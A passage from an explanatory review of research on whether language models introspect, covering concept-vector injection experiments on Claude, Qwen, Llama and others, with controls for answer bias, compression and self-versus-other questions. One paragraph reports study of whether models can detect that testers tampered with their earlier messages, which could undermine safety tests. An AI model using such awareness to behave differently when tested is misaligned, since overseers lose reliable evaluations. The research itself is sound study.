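| None | None | Usually disowns "bread" |
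| Bread | The sentence, before the reply | Disowns "bread" less often |
| A different word | The sentence, before the reply | No comparable drop |
| Bread | The question, after the reply | No similar effect |

Injecting the vector for a different word controls for a general bias better than asking the 20 unrelated questions. The question stays the same, so the model's initial leaning toward each answer does too, and only the match between vector and word changes. If any disturbance made the model agreeable or unsure of itself, a volcano vector should have made it accept "bread" too.

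The injection after the reply rules out the explanation that a bread concept active at the moment of answering makes "bread" seem a natural thing to have said. If that were the cause, adding the vector during the question should have worked at least as well as adding it before the word appeared, and it did not. The model's answer depends on what was active before the word appeared.

Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model checks the word against its earlier intentions, meaning its stored predictions of what it was about to say. The model might instead work out afresh, from the text, whether "bread" was a likely reply. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between these two, and the experiment does not show where in that range the model falls.

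The difficulty is that the vector changes how the model represents the sentence. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Lindsey's paper proposed that the injection leaves the model less certain that the original text had nothing to do with bread. On this account, the model judges that "bread" fits because its representation of the sentence now has something to do with bread, and it doesn't consult any intention.

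Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but a model can repeat a sentence correctly even when its interpretation of it has changed. A better test would be to inject only at the last position before the reply, where the model computes its next word. If that injection alone made the model accept "bread", a changed reading of the sentence could not be the explanation.

Even the intention account may require only a simple comparison. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads could compare the word in the reply with the word the model had been about to produce. A mismatch would lead to an apology. Such a mechanism uses an earlier state to answer a question about that state, but it need not represent the state as an intention.

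The injection worked best slightly more than halfway up the network. Injecting at the layer two-thirds of the way up, which was best for detecting and naming thoughts, had no effect. The clearest contrast is with the experiment on naming a word while reading a line, which used the same kind of prompt, concept vectors and injection positions but depended on a different layer. Lindsey concludes that introspection in these models is a collection of separate mechanisms. Success on one indirect question is therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

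When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. It must have invented these explanations, because the experimenter had picked the word at random. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model gave its reason confidently. In the other, the "bread" example, it called its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. The first few words of an answer can thus depend on the model's activations while the rest is confabulated, which is a good reason to score only the choice between "meant it" and "accident".

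Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 again showed the largest effect, though many other models showed some. The ability matters outside research on introspection because safety researchers often write part of a model's reply for it when testing it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigate whether frontier models can tell when someone has tampered with their earlier messages. If models can tell, these tests could be less valid.

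### Later tests on Claude

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adapted the injected-thought test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens, to find a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Adding that vector makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token at some point afterwards. Like the logit lens, the tool can show which words an activation makes more likely.

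Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and began its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without any injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which is also one of the false answers that helpful-only Opus 4 gave most often. The lens already showed "elephant" while the model was processing the user's question. When the researchers injected a vector for a different concept during the question, the model named that concept on most trials.

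With a vector for lightning, for instance, the model named lightning only when the reply called for the content of the thought, so the vector had not created a constant tendency to say the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the experiment as asking Claude what, if anything, it noticed. But the model was completing a reply that already claimed detection, so the experiment tested only naming and does not show how often Sonnet 4.5 would have said "yes" unprompted.

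Gurnee and colleagues then split ordinary concept vectors, made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" method, into two parts. The directions that the lens associates with words formed one part, which made up only 6% to 7% of the vectors' variance. When they injected this part alone, scaled up to the same size, the model named the concept nearly as often as it did with the lens vectors. It rarely did so with the remaining part, even at several times the strength.

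Naming therefore seems to depend on the small part of the vector that disposes the model to produce related words, as one would expect if the model were translating. The same split would also be a good test of the model's "yes" answer. If the other 93% of the vector made a model report an injected thought it couldn't name, a disposition to say the concept word would be unlikely to explain the "yes".

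Lindsey's remaining experiment used instructions instead of a question. The model was told to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model, the concept was more active when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. In most models, it stayed above its normal level even with the instruction not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the activity faded by the final layer, so the concept was present without causing the model to write the word. Lindsey cautions that this kind of control may not require introspection.

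Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5 and found that mentioning a concept activated it almost as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". Because the prompt had told the model to concentrate, words like "thinking" may only describe the task rather than represent having a thought about oranges.

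Anthropic reports that when a concept became active despite an instruction not to think about it, the lens also frequently showed "damn" and "failure". These words could be a response to the model's own lapse. The model could also have learned from text alone to associate such instructions with failure, since people who write about trying not to think of a white bear usually go on to describe failing. Finding "damn" just as often on trials where the concept stayed inactive would favor the second explanation.

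## Does injection push every answer towards yes?

Lindsey's unrelated questions could reveal only a bias strong enough to overturn a firm "no". A weaker bias could still produce a "yes" to questions where the model's "no" was already uncertain, and the question about injected thoughts may be one of them.

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet found this pattern in small open models. Godet asked the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, as a control, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Without injection, the model answered "no" to both. As Godet added an "all caps" vector at increasing strength, the logit difference rose similarly on both questions. At a strength of about 6, the model said "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, which would look like introspection to anyone who counted only the answers.

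Godet attributes this to the model getting confused. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" averages roughly zero, so if a model starts with a firm "no", almost any large disturbance will move that difference towards zero. At high injection strengths, some answers then come out as "yes", whatever the question.

A reader who repeated the test on Gemma 2, another open model family, got mixed results. For some concepts, the answers to both questions shifted together. With a "logic" vector in the 27-billion-parameter version, the model's answer to the detection question changed to "yes", while its tendency to answer "yes" to the control question fell below its starting level. Confusion doesn't explain this result, because it should have raised both. But these were selected examples, and the reader found no consistent internal difference between the concepts that separated the two questions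 and those that didn't.

### Why counting answers can miss a bias

Suppose injection adds 4 to the logit difference on every question. If a question starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.00005 to 0.0025, and an experimenter would need about 1,200 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one "yes". If the question starts at −2, the same push raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. The odds of "yes" grow about 55-fold in both cases, but a count of answers would show only the second increase.

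The remedy is to measure the logit difference on each question with and without injection, and then compare the changes:

shift = logit difference with injection − logit difference without injection

score = shift on the detection question − shift on a factual question

This is the baseline-corrected score. In the earlier toy example, injection raised the recogniser's logit difference by 5 on the question about its own state and did not change it on the question about the moon, so the recogniser scores 5. The biased translator's logit difference rose by 5 on both questions, so it scores 0.

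### Fourteen open models

Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) reports this score for 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Sridharan gave the models Lindsey's explanation of injected thoughts, then asked, "Did you detect an injected thought? Respond with only YES or NO." The factual questions were ones whose answer is obviously no, such as "Is the Earth flat?" The experiment covered 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths.

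The mean score was +0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to +0.16). Sridharan calls the results mixed but largely deflationary, meaning they mostly count against introspection.

Scores varied widely between models. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The mean is therefore a poor guide to any one model. It is also a rough estimate for open models in general, because with scores this far apart, a sample of 14 models can give that wider average only to within about one logit in either direction. The much narrower interval must come from counting many measurements on the same models as separate evidence.

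Each model's score is an average over layers from 14% to 100% of the way up the network. Averaging would understate an ability that worked only at certain depths, as Opus 4.1's seemed to. Picking the best layer after seeing the results would inflate the score, so a fair test would choose the layer using one set of concepts and report the score on another.

### Compression and unequal starting points

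Sridharan found that a question's starting point largely predicted how far injection moved it. Questions that began with a very firm "no" moved furthest towards "yes". Injection seemed to shrink the gap between the two answers, an effect that Sridharan calls compression. In its simplest form, injection removes a fixed fraction c of whatever logit difference the model starts with:

shift = −c × starting logit difference

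With c at 0.4, a question that starts at −10 moves up by 4, and one that starts at −2 moves up by only 0.8. The baseline-corrected score removes a bias that adds the same amount to every question, but it doesn't remove compression. If compression is the only effect, the score becomes

score = c × (factual starting point − detection starting point)

and this is zero only if the two questions start at the same place.

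According to Sridharan's project page, *The Logit Experiment*, Qwen-32B's factual questions started at −8.9 and rose by 3.55, about 40% of the way to zero. Its detection question started at −2.4, so the same compression would have raised it by 0.96, and it rose by 0.72. Compression alone therefore predicts a score of about −2.6, close to the measured −2.83. Nearly all of the negative score follows from the unequal starting points, although the project page describes the introspective signal as collapsing entirely at this size.

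The large positive scores need the same check. If a detection question started at −12 and the factual questions at −4, compressing both by 40% would give a score of +3.2 without any recognition.

Two smaller Qwen models allow a fairer comparison, because their starting points lie closer together:

| Model | Detection question, start | Factual questions, start | Mean score | Concepts with a positive score |
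|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | −15.5 | −17.8 | −0.52 | 18 of 50 |
| Qwen-14B | −25.1 | −25.5 | −0.35 | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen-32B | −2.4 | −8.9 | −2.83 | 0 of 50 |

In the 8B and 14B models, the detection question shifted slightly less than the factual ones. The factual shift accounted for 80% of the variation in the detection shift in the 8B model and 88% in the 14B model. This is better evidence against recognition than the Qwen-32B result, at least if recognition is an ability that works across many layers.

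In the 8B model, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.996) when Sridharan injected near the top, as one would expect if the vector acted almost directly on the output. The correlation was only 0.40 for injection at layer 5 of 36. The layers with the best scores were also in the lower half of the network. Stronger injection lowered the score, from −0.29 at strength 3.5 to −0.84 at strength 6, because the factual answers moved even more than the detection answer.

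Scores also varied by concept. In the 8B model, the satellites vector scored +2.45 and the secrecy vector scored −2.86. The secrecy vector shifted the detection question towards yes by 6.3 logits, which would look impressive on its own, but it shifted the factual questions towards yes by 9.2.

A better control would use many factual questions whose answers have a wide range of starting points. The experimenter could estimate how far injection normally moves an answer from any given starting point, then check whether the answer to the detection question moves further than that. This would correct for compression without needing a perfectly matched pair of questions.

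The *Latent Introspection* team raised another problem in a comment on Sridharan's post. Sridharan left the vector on while the model answered, so it acted directly on the activations that produced "yes" or "no". The team injects only into earlier text and turns the vector off before the model answers. They say this greatly reduces the noise. The objection applies to Lindsey's main experiment too, where injection continued until the end of the answer.

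### Asking the opposite question

If injection simply favours "yes", it should do so even when "yes" is the right answer. Compression should instead weaken a firm "yes" just as it weakens a firm "no". To test this, Sridharan replaced "Is the Earth flat?" with "Is the Earth round?" and the detection question with "Was this a control trial (no injection)?"

The predictions below assume that, without injection, the model starts with "no" on the original questions and "yes" on the inverted ones. "Up" means towards "yes".

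| If the only effect is | "Did you detect an injected thought?" | "Was this a control trial?" | "Is the Earth flat?" | "Is the Earth round?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant push towards "yes" | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Compression | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Recognition | Up | Down | No change | No change |

The results did not match any one row. In Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, injection moved answers to the obvious "yes" questions strongly towards "no", which a constant push towards "yes" can't explain. In Qwen-235B, answers to both the control-trial question and the factual questions moved towards "no". Since the model also became less sure about the shape of the Earth, the shift on the control-trial question isn't enough to show recognition.

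Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on both kinds of question. Qwen-14B's answers to the factual questions became less certain, but it became much more likely to call an injection trial a control trial, the opposite of what we would expect from recognition. Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the factual ones. Recognition combined with a mild push towards "yes" would produce this pattern, but one such model among 14 is weak evidence when the others vary so much.

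Sridharan suspects that the wording of the control-trial question confused some models, since it mentions both a control trial and the absence of an injection. Plotting the questions by starting point instead of by model showed more clearly that large logit differences in either direction mostly move towards zero. So in many of these models, injection makes the answer less certain. This looks like a bias towards "yes" mainly because nearly all the original questions start from "no".

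### Asking about one concept and injecting another

In Sridharan's third test, the question names a concept. For example, the experimenter tells the model that a thought about oceans may have been injected and asks, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" The injected vector stands for oceans on some trials and for a very different concept, such as masquerades, on others. The different concept is chosen from the five whose vectors are least similar in direction to the one for oceans. If the model can identify the injected concept, it should lean towards "yes" more strongly when that concept matches the one in the question.

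None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. Sridharan concludes that they fail two of Lindsey's conditions, metacognitive representation and internality.

The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The recogniser in the toy example would notice a thought about masquerades but could not tell what it was about. Since the prompt mentions only oceans, the recogniser would say "yes" in both cases and so show no difference either. The null result counts against the model knowing the content of the injected thought, but not against it noticing that something is off. Lederman and Mahowald argue that large open models can notice that something is off without reliably knowing the content.

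The claim about internality is even weaker, because the experiment meets that condition by design. Sridharan reads the logits at the first token of the answer, before the model has any visible output to draw on.

The result also bears on Shiller's playwright objection, that a model says "yes" to bring up the injected concept. If that were the main cause, an oceans vector should have pushed answers towards "yes" most when the question was about oceans. The evidence is limited because Sridharan told the models to answer only YES or NO, which left them little opportunity to bring anything up.

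Both compression and a recogniser that ignores content predict the same null result, so the mismatch test can't decide between them.

### A detection signal that vanishes

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They told it they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected one. They added the vector only at that sentence's tokens, so they had stopped adding it by the time the model answered.

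Without injection, the logit difference was −3.96. Injection at the lowest layer with strength 5 raised it by 3.19 on average. Accuracy at this setting was 97.3%, where chance is 50%, by the researchers' measure, which corrects for the model's initial preference for "no". But the average logit difference was still about −0.8, so the model would typically have answered "no".

The same injection raised the logit difference by 3.22 on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on these questions and on the question about injected thoughts had a correlation of 0.999. The shifts were also the same size, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. The baseline-corrected score averaged −0.01, so there was no effect specific to the question about injected thoughts.

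This result shows that turning the vector off before the answer doesn't always remove the problem. It also doesn't fit simple compression, because from layer 8 upwards injection slightly lowered the logit difference on both kinds of question, by 0.1 to 0.4 on average, even though the detection question already favoured "no".

The follow-up paper, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, contradicts itself about this control. In the main text, it repeats the conclusion that a general shift explains the "yes" answers. In an appendix, it gives the same correlation but attributes the near-zero average to the control question alone, and concludes that the "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection. The layer-by-layer figures in the earlier paper support the main text, since the two shifts nearly match at every layer.

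Lindsey's control on Opus 4.1 doesn't settle whether the same happens in a much larger model, because Lindsey reported the rate of "yes" answers and not the logits.

### Which sentence, and which injection was stronger

Godet suggested avoiding the problem by comparing two situations with equally strong disturbances. An experimenter could inject a thought into either the first or the second half of a prompt and ask the model which half contained it. Injection might still make the model less certain, but that would not help it choose the correct half.

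Hahami and colleagues used two questions of this kind. In the first, they showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and took the number with the highest logit as its answer. They injected the vector into each of the ten sentences in turn, so a model that always chose the same number would be right only 10% of the time.

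In the second, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for answering "1" or "2" would cancel out.

The best accuracy on location was 88% (chance was 10%), with injection at layer 2. The best accuracy on strength was 83% (chance was 50%), with injection at layer 3 and strengths of 3 and 7. A bias towards "yes" can't produce either result, because "yes" is not among the possible answers. A general loss of confidence can't either, since it would only spread the answers more evenly.

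Both abilities depended on injecting at an early layer. Location accuracy was at or below chance from layer 11 upwards, and strength accuracy averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30. In the follow-up paper, location accuracy peaked at about 65% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 88% for the 8B model, while a 1B model did no better than chance. But averaged over all layers and strengths, the 8B model scored 16.8% on location and 44.1% on strength.

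Hahami and colleagues explain the dependence on depth by tracing what happens after an injection at layer 2. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads, which carry information between token positions, increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The correct sentence number took more layers to emerge. With five sentences, where chance was 20%, the logit lens gave the correct number on 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. A later injection leaves the model fewer layers to work out the number, and the disturbance also fades as it passes through the network.

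### Does locating a disturbance require recognising it?

A model could answer the location question without recognising anything about its own state. The injected sentence might attract more attention than the other nine, and the model might copy the number printed beside it. The answer would then be a translation of the disturbance's position, much as "I am thinking about bread" may be a translation of its content. The strength question might work the same way if the stronger injection attracts more attention. The model also didn't have to notice anything unprompted in the location test, because the experimenter had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

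Rubin and colleagues tested how easily the location can be recovered by giving OLMo 3 32B a version with nine sentences and training a linear probe to identify the injected one from the activation at the last token. Early in pre-training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right on 98.3% of trials while the model itself was at chance (11.1%), so the activation contained the location long before the model could report it. In the finished base model, the probe was right on 99.1% of trials and the model on 89.6%.

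Some of the trace was there before any training. In networks with random weights, a probe identified the injected sentence on 31.5% of trials just after the list and on 21.5% after 256 more tokens. These networks have learned nothing, so they can't recognise anything. A disturbance to one sentence leaves a trace in later tokens because of how a transformer passes information between positions. Rubin and colleagues caution that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the trace the probe detects.

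The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the injection layer. With injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model was right on only 37.7% of trials, though the probe still reached 83.1%.

Training on the task can close such a gap. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained the 1B Llama model on examples of the location task, and its average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. The paper interprets this as unlocking an ability to introspect. A simpler interpretation is that the model learned to turn an available trace into a number. On the strength question, which was not part of the training, its score rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

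The test by Zou and colleagues is harder because the model must choose one of ten labelled tokens or answer "none". If injection only made the model less likely to answer "none", about one in ten of the positions it named would be right.

They tested three models with six sets of labels, such as digits and letters, in ordered and shuffled versions:

| Model | Correct position on injection trials | Correct "none" on control trials |
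|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

All three did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, though the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to locate. The "none" answer matters because, with shuffled digits as labels, Llama named a position on 87% of control trials, in which nothing had been injected.

Zou and colleagues also found that one group of attention heads largely determined whether the models named a position, and a separate group largely determined which position they named. When the researchers reset the first group to its values from a control trial, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the second group still supplied the location. Information about the location was therefore not enough to produce a report. The first group's contribution is the closest thing in this task to the recogniser's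 variable u, and it is the researchers' best argument for calling the result introspective access.

Results with random vectors support the same distinction. In Zou and colleagues' test, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors left location accuracy below chance. In Rubin and colleagues' test, which had no "none" option, OLMo located random vectors on 32.6% of trials and concept vectors on 42.8%, with injection at layer 6. The two results could both be explained if a random vector gives the model some information about its position but usually doesn't stop the model from answering "none". The models and injection settings also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

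Godet ran a location test with five sentences, then changed the question to "Which sentence do you prefer?" Accuracy fell to chance, so injection doesn't make a sentence's number the answer to every question. Godet thinks it plausible that the model perceives an injected sentence as "more abstract" or "standing out", and counts this as introspective awareness. But a sentence full of spelling mistakes would stand out too, so a model that picks the odd one out may be reporting something strange about the text without representing the strangeness as a fact about its own processing.

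## False questions in the same format, and noticing without knowing what

"Is the Earth flat?" and "Do you detect an injected thought?" differ in more than their starting points. The model has seen the answer to the first question many times in training, and nothing in the conversation casts doubt on it. The second question is about the model itself and follows an explanation that half of the trials contain an injected thought. Injection might make a model more likely to accept strange claims about itself, or to accept whatever a researcher has just described as happening half the time. A question about the Earth would not reveal either tendency. The factual questions in *Introspection or entropy?* followed the explanation about injected thoughts but were unrelated to it.

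A closer control keeps the format of the detection question but asks about something false. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) wrote several such questions for *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. They first repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. They injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths in Qwen (61,575 trials) and at eight layers and four strengths in Llama (26,272 trials). Claude 3 Haiku graded separately whether each answer was coherent, whether it claimed a detection and whether it named the right concept.

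Neither model claimed to detect anything on control trials. With injection at strengths 5 and 6 in the layers that worked best, Qwen claimed to detect something in roughly 30% to 60% of its coherent answers.

Lederman and Mahowald also repeated Lindsey's test for a general bias towards "yes". They asked each model 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injection trials per question, using the ten concepts that the model had detected most often. Among the questions that Qwen normally answered with "no", only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" drew many "yes" answers (22.7%). For Llama, the only such question was whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

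Without injection, Qwen got two of the 20 questions wrong, saying that it could remember past conversations and that a household fire could destroy diamonds. Under injection, it gave these answers on only 54.0% and 51.5% of trials. Compression would produce such a fall, but the researchers asked each question only once without injection, so "yes" may have been only slightly more likely than "no" to begin with.

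They also used the logit lens to look for a bias towards "yes" too small to change the answers. On questions the models answered "no" to without injection, injection didn't make "yes" more likely relative to "no" in most layers, and often made it less likely. For some injection layers, "yes" became slightly more likely towards the end of the network. By the standard control, then, neither model had much bias.

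### Hands and a cow

The closer controls copy the structure of the detection prompt. In one, the researcher claims to be able to change whether the model has hands it can feel, says the sensation will be turned on in half of the trials, and asks, "Do you have hands you can feel right now?" In three similar prompts, the researcher asks whether the model is seeing visual images, can touch anything or can see the user's face. In another, the researcher asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, again with half of the trials as controls.

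Without injection, Qwen always said "no" to the question about the cow. With injection, its rate of "yes" answers peaked at 12% to 16% at layer 30 and fell at later layers. Injection also made it somewhat more likely to accept the false claims about hands and other experiences. Qwen hardly ever said under injection that penguins live at the North Pole, so even 12% is high. The standard control did not detect a bias that appears when a prompt presents a strange claim as something that happens on half of the trials.

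Lederman and Mahowald still take the results as a point in favour of introspection. Qwen said "yes" to injected thoughts more often than to hands or to the cow. They think this is because the experimenter really can inject thoughts, which is consistent with the model having some genuine access to its state.

But a bias would produce the same order if the more plausible questions started closer to "yes". A detection rate of 60% means odds of 1.5, and 16% for the cow means odds of about 0.19, a difference of nearly a factor of eight, or about 2 logits. If injection pushed both answers up equally, the detection question would only need to start 2 logits higher, which is plausible when the alternative involves Donald Trump and a cow. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to compare logit shifts on all of these questions and correct for compression.

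### Did someone inject a thought into another model?

Another false question concerns a different model's state. Lederman and Mahowald show Qwen or Llama a transcript in which a researcher gives the usual explanation to "another AI model", which replies "Ok." The researcher then asks that model whether it detects an injected thought, and the transcript stops. Qwen or Llama must say whether it believes someone injected a thought into the other model. The other model is fictional, and its "Ok." is the only evidence about its state. Lederman and Mahowald inject the vector into Qwen or Llama.

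Without injection, neither model ever answered "yes". With injection, both often did, and at many layers they answered "yes" about the other model roughly as often as about themselves. With injection at layers 65 to 75 at the highest strengths, Qwen answered "yes" more often about the other model than about itself. At such layers, a "yes" about the model's own state is very weak evidence of recognition, because the model gives the same answer about a state it has no access to.

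This doesn't prove that the model noticed nothing. In the toy example, the recogniser's variable u raised the score for "yes" only when the question was about the model's own state. In a real network, registering that something is out of place might raise that score for any question about injected thoughts, including one about another model. A "yes" to that question would be false, but it would still depend on something the network had noticed.

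At earlier layers, the two rates differed. With injection at layer 25 and strength 6, Qwen answered "yes" about itself 51 percentage points more often than about the other model. The gap was 46 points at layer 30 and strength 5. Llama's largest gap was 15 points, at layer 40 and strength 7. A bias towards accepting claims about injected thoughts should have affected both questions, so the gap looked like evidence for what Lederman and Mahowald call direct access. In direct access, the model uses the internal state itself rather than inferring an injection from how the prompt looks to it.

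The gap could also arise because models hesitate to attribute strange mental states to others. To test this, the researchers replaced "Ok." with the concept word, so that in the trials for blood the transcript read "Blood." That gives any reader some reason to suspect an injection. Even with no vector present, Qwen said "yes" about the other model on 58% of trials and Llama on 29%. When the word appeared in their own earlier turn, both said "yes" about themselves on 0% of trials. The models were therefore more willing to attribute an injected thought to another model than to themselves, the opposite of what this hesitation would produce.

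The zero here is also more informative than the zero in the original experiment, where every control trial used the same text, because here the odd word changed with the concept.

Injecting the matching vector reduced how often Qwen answered "yes" about the other model from 58% to a low of 34%, at layer 45. A general push towards "yes" would have raised the rate, and compression alone would not have lowered it below 50%. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that an active blood vector makes the model treat "Blood." as a more normal thing to say. Llama's rate rose slightly instead, so this explanation may apply only to Qwen.

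### A long prompt and a short one

The comparison between self and other had a simpler flaw. The original question comes in a short live exchange, while the question about the other model follows a long message that quotes a whole conversation. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote three long versions of the question about the model itself. The most direct one ended, "Based on your current internals, do you detect an injected thought now?"

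With injection at the early layers, Qwen answered "yes" to each of the three about as rarely as it did to the long question about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers treated the gap between the two original questions as evidence for direct access. They now think prompt length produced the gap.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried a short version of the question about another model. Qwen and a second model, "Chat", both replied "Ok." in the same conversation, and the researcher asked Qwen whether it detected a thought injected into Chat. Qwen answered "yes" far more often than it had with the long prompt, though often still less than when asked about itself in the original experiment. The researchers think this smaller gap between self and other supports direct access, but they trust it less than they once trusted the larger one, because the results depend heavily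 on the prompt and Chat speaks in a non-standard role that Qwen is unlikely to have encountered before.

An effect remains in Qwen's early layers, where the original detection question drew more "yes" answers than the questions about the cow, bodily experiences and, in most cases, the thoughts of Chat. Something beyond a general readiness to accept odd claims seems to contribute there. But the effect is fragile. If Qwen can detect its own state, it should be able to report it at the end of a long message as well as a short one, and it mostly failed to do so at the end of long ones.

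### Why Qwen says "apple"

When the models claimed a detection, they often could not identify the concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". The share was above 85% at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, the region where the effect on "yes" looked most like direct access. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Dog" ranked second for Qwen and third for Llama.

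Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word. Without injection, it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% for "Pick a random word". The detection prompt alone doesn't make "apple" likely, since without injection its probability never rose above 0.014% at any layer. Llama's preference for "apple" is harder to explain, because it gives the word a probability of 0.01% for "Name a word" and favours "Cloud". Anthropic's helpful-only Opus 4 also tended to name apples when it falsely claimed to detect something.

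Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with access to the content should make mistakes that resemble the injected concept. For example, a bread vector might produce "butter". Their grading rules weaken this argument. They told the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient and to count anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so it would probably have accepted "butter" for "bread". Few near misses could therefore appear among the wrong answers.

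The size of the apple effect is better evidence, since a model that could read the content wouldn't give the same answer for hundreds of different concepts. Qwen's other wrong guesses also defaulted to ordinary, pleasant things. After removing every "apple", the researchers had 918 guesses left, which were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more pleasant (6.59 against 5.79 on a nine-point scale).

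### Changing the name without changing the "yes"

The trials with "Blood." in place of "Ok." also show that naming can improve in a way that doesn't depend on detection. When the concept word appeared in the transcript, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 10.5% to 30.9% with injection at layer 65, and Llama's rose from 4.5% to 17.1% with injection at layer 50. Detection also rose, but by less. The extra correct names are weak evidence of introspection, because the model could read the answer in the conversation.

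In a third experiment, on Qwen at strength 6, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Qwen said "yes" about as often as when the vector stayed on throughout the answer, but it mentioned the correct concept far less often. The drop was largest for injection in the middle and later layers, where Qwen had been best at naming the concept.

So the model can say "yes" without a vector acting on the answer as it writes. To name the concept correctly, it usually does need the vector to be active then, as one would expect if the vector makes the concept word more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this "concept leakage". It is a form of translation that can follow a "yes" whether or not the "yes" came from recognition.

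In a fourth experiment, Lederman and Mahowald injected concept vectors at layers 20 to 35 and measured how far into its answer Qwen named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. They propose that Qwen produces "apple" early by default and names the right concept only if the vector has time to override that default.

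The delay alone doesn't show that the model lacks the content, because a person with a word on the tip of their tongue would be slow too. But Qwen was also inconsistent, naming the right concept every time for only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. If it had only been slow to retrieve a stored answer, it should have found the same answer more often when the researchers repeated the trial.

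Other models show a similar imbalance. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, found the imbalance in the only condition where its Llama model detected anything. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% with a random vector, and none without an injection. It named the concept in 3.3% of trials, or about once for every 18 detections.

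Gemma-3-27B may be an exception in the image study. The researchers measured how often injection alone, without a question about thoughts, made each model name the concept. For Qwen3-VL-8B this happened on 8.7% of trials, so asking about thoughts made it name the concept less often. Among the models that followed the instructions for the comparison, only Gemma-3-27B did better when asked about thoughts than under injection alone. At its best layer and strength, it detected and correctly named the concept on 34.7% of trials without claiming to have seen it in the image. This improvement depends on the question, so it is hard to explain by an active vector simply making the word more likely. Detection without content may therefore be common in open models but not universal. Detection without content would also explain why naming the right concept in the question made no significant difference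 to the 14 models in *Introspection or entropy?*.

### Two tests in one question

Lindsey's question, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?", is an indirect question followed by a content question. A single score for both parts doesn't show how well the model did on each. Suppose one model detects half of the injections and names the concept correctly in a fifth of those cases. Another detects only a tenth but names the concept correctly every time it does. Both score 10%, although the first detected five times as many injections.

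The combined score can also lead an experimenter to inject at the wrong layer. Qwen named concepts best with injection at about layer 70, where it was also most likely to say "yes" about the other model. Its "yes" answers about itself stood out most at about layer 30. An experimenter who tuned for the most correct names would therefore choose layer 70 and get "yes" answers with little value as evidence. Lindsey used such a combined score to find the best layer for Opus 4.1. Nobody has published the other-model control for Opus 4.1, so we don't know whether the same thing happened there.

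The content question may change the answer to the indirect one. A model that registers an anomaly but can't describe it might answer "no" because a "yes" would require a description, or it might answer "yes" and invent a description. Asking only for "yes" or "no" is safer. An experimenter who also wants to test naming can ask for the content in a separate run, after the injection has stopped. The experimenter then needs to compare the rate of correct names with how often the same injection makes the model produce the word when the question is unrelated to thoughts.

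### The comparison with human self-report

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model that detects an anomaly and then invents its content to the people described in a classic psychology review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In it, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually can't observe the process behind their own judgements. When they explain a judgement, they choose a cause that sounds plausible and sincerely report it.

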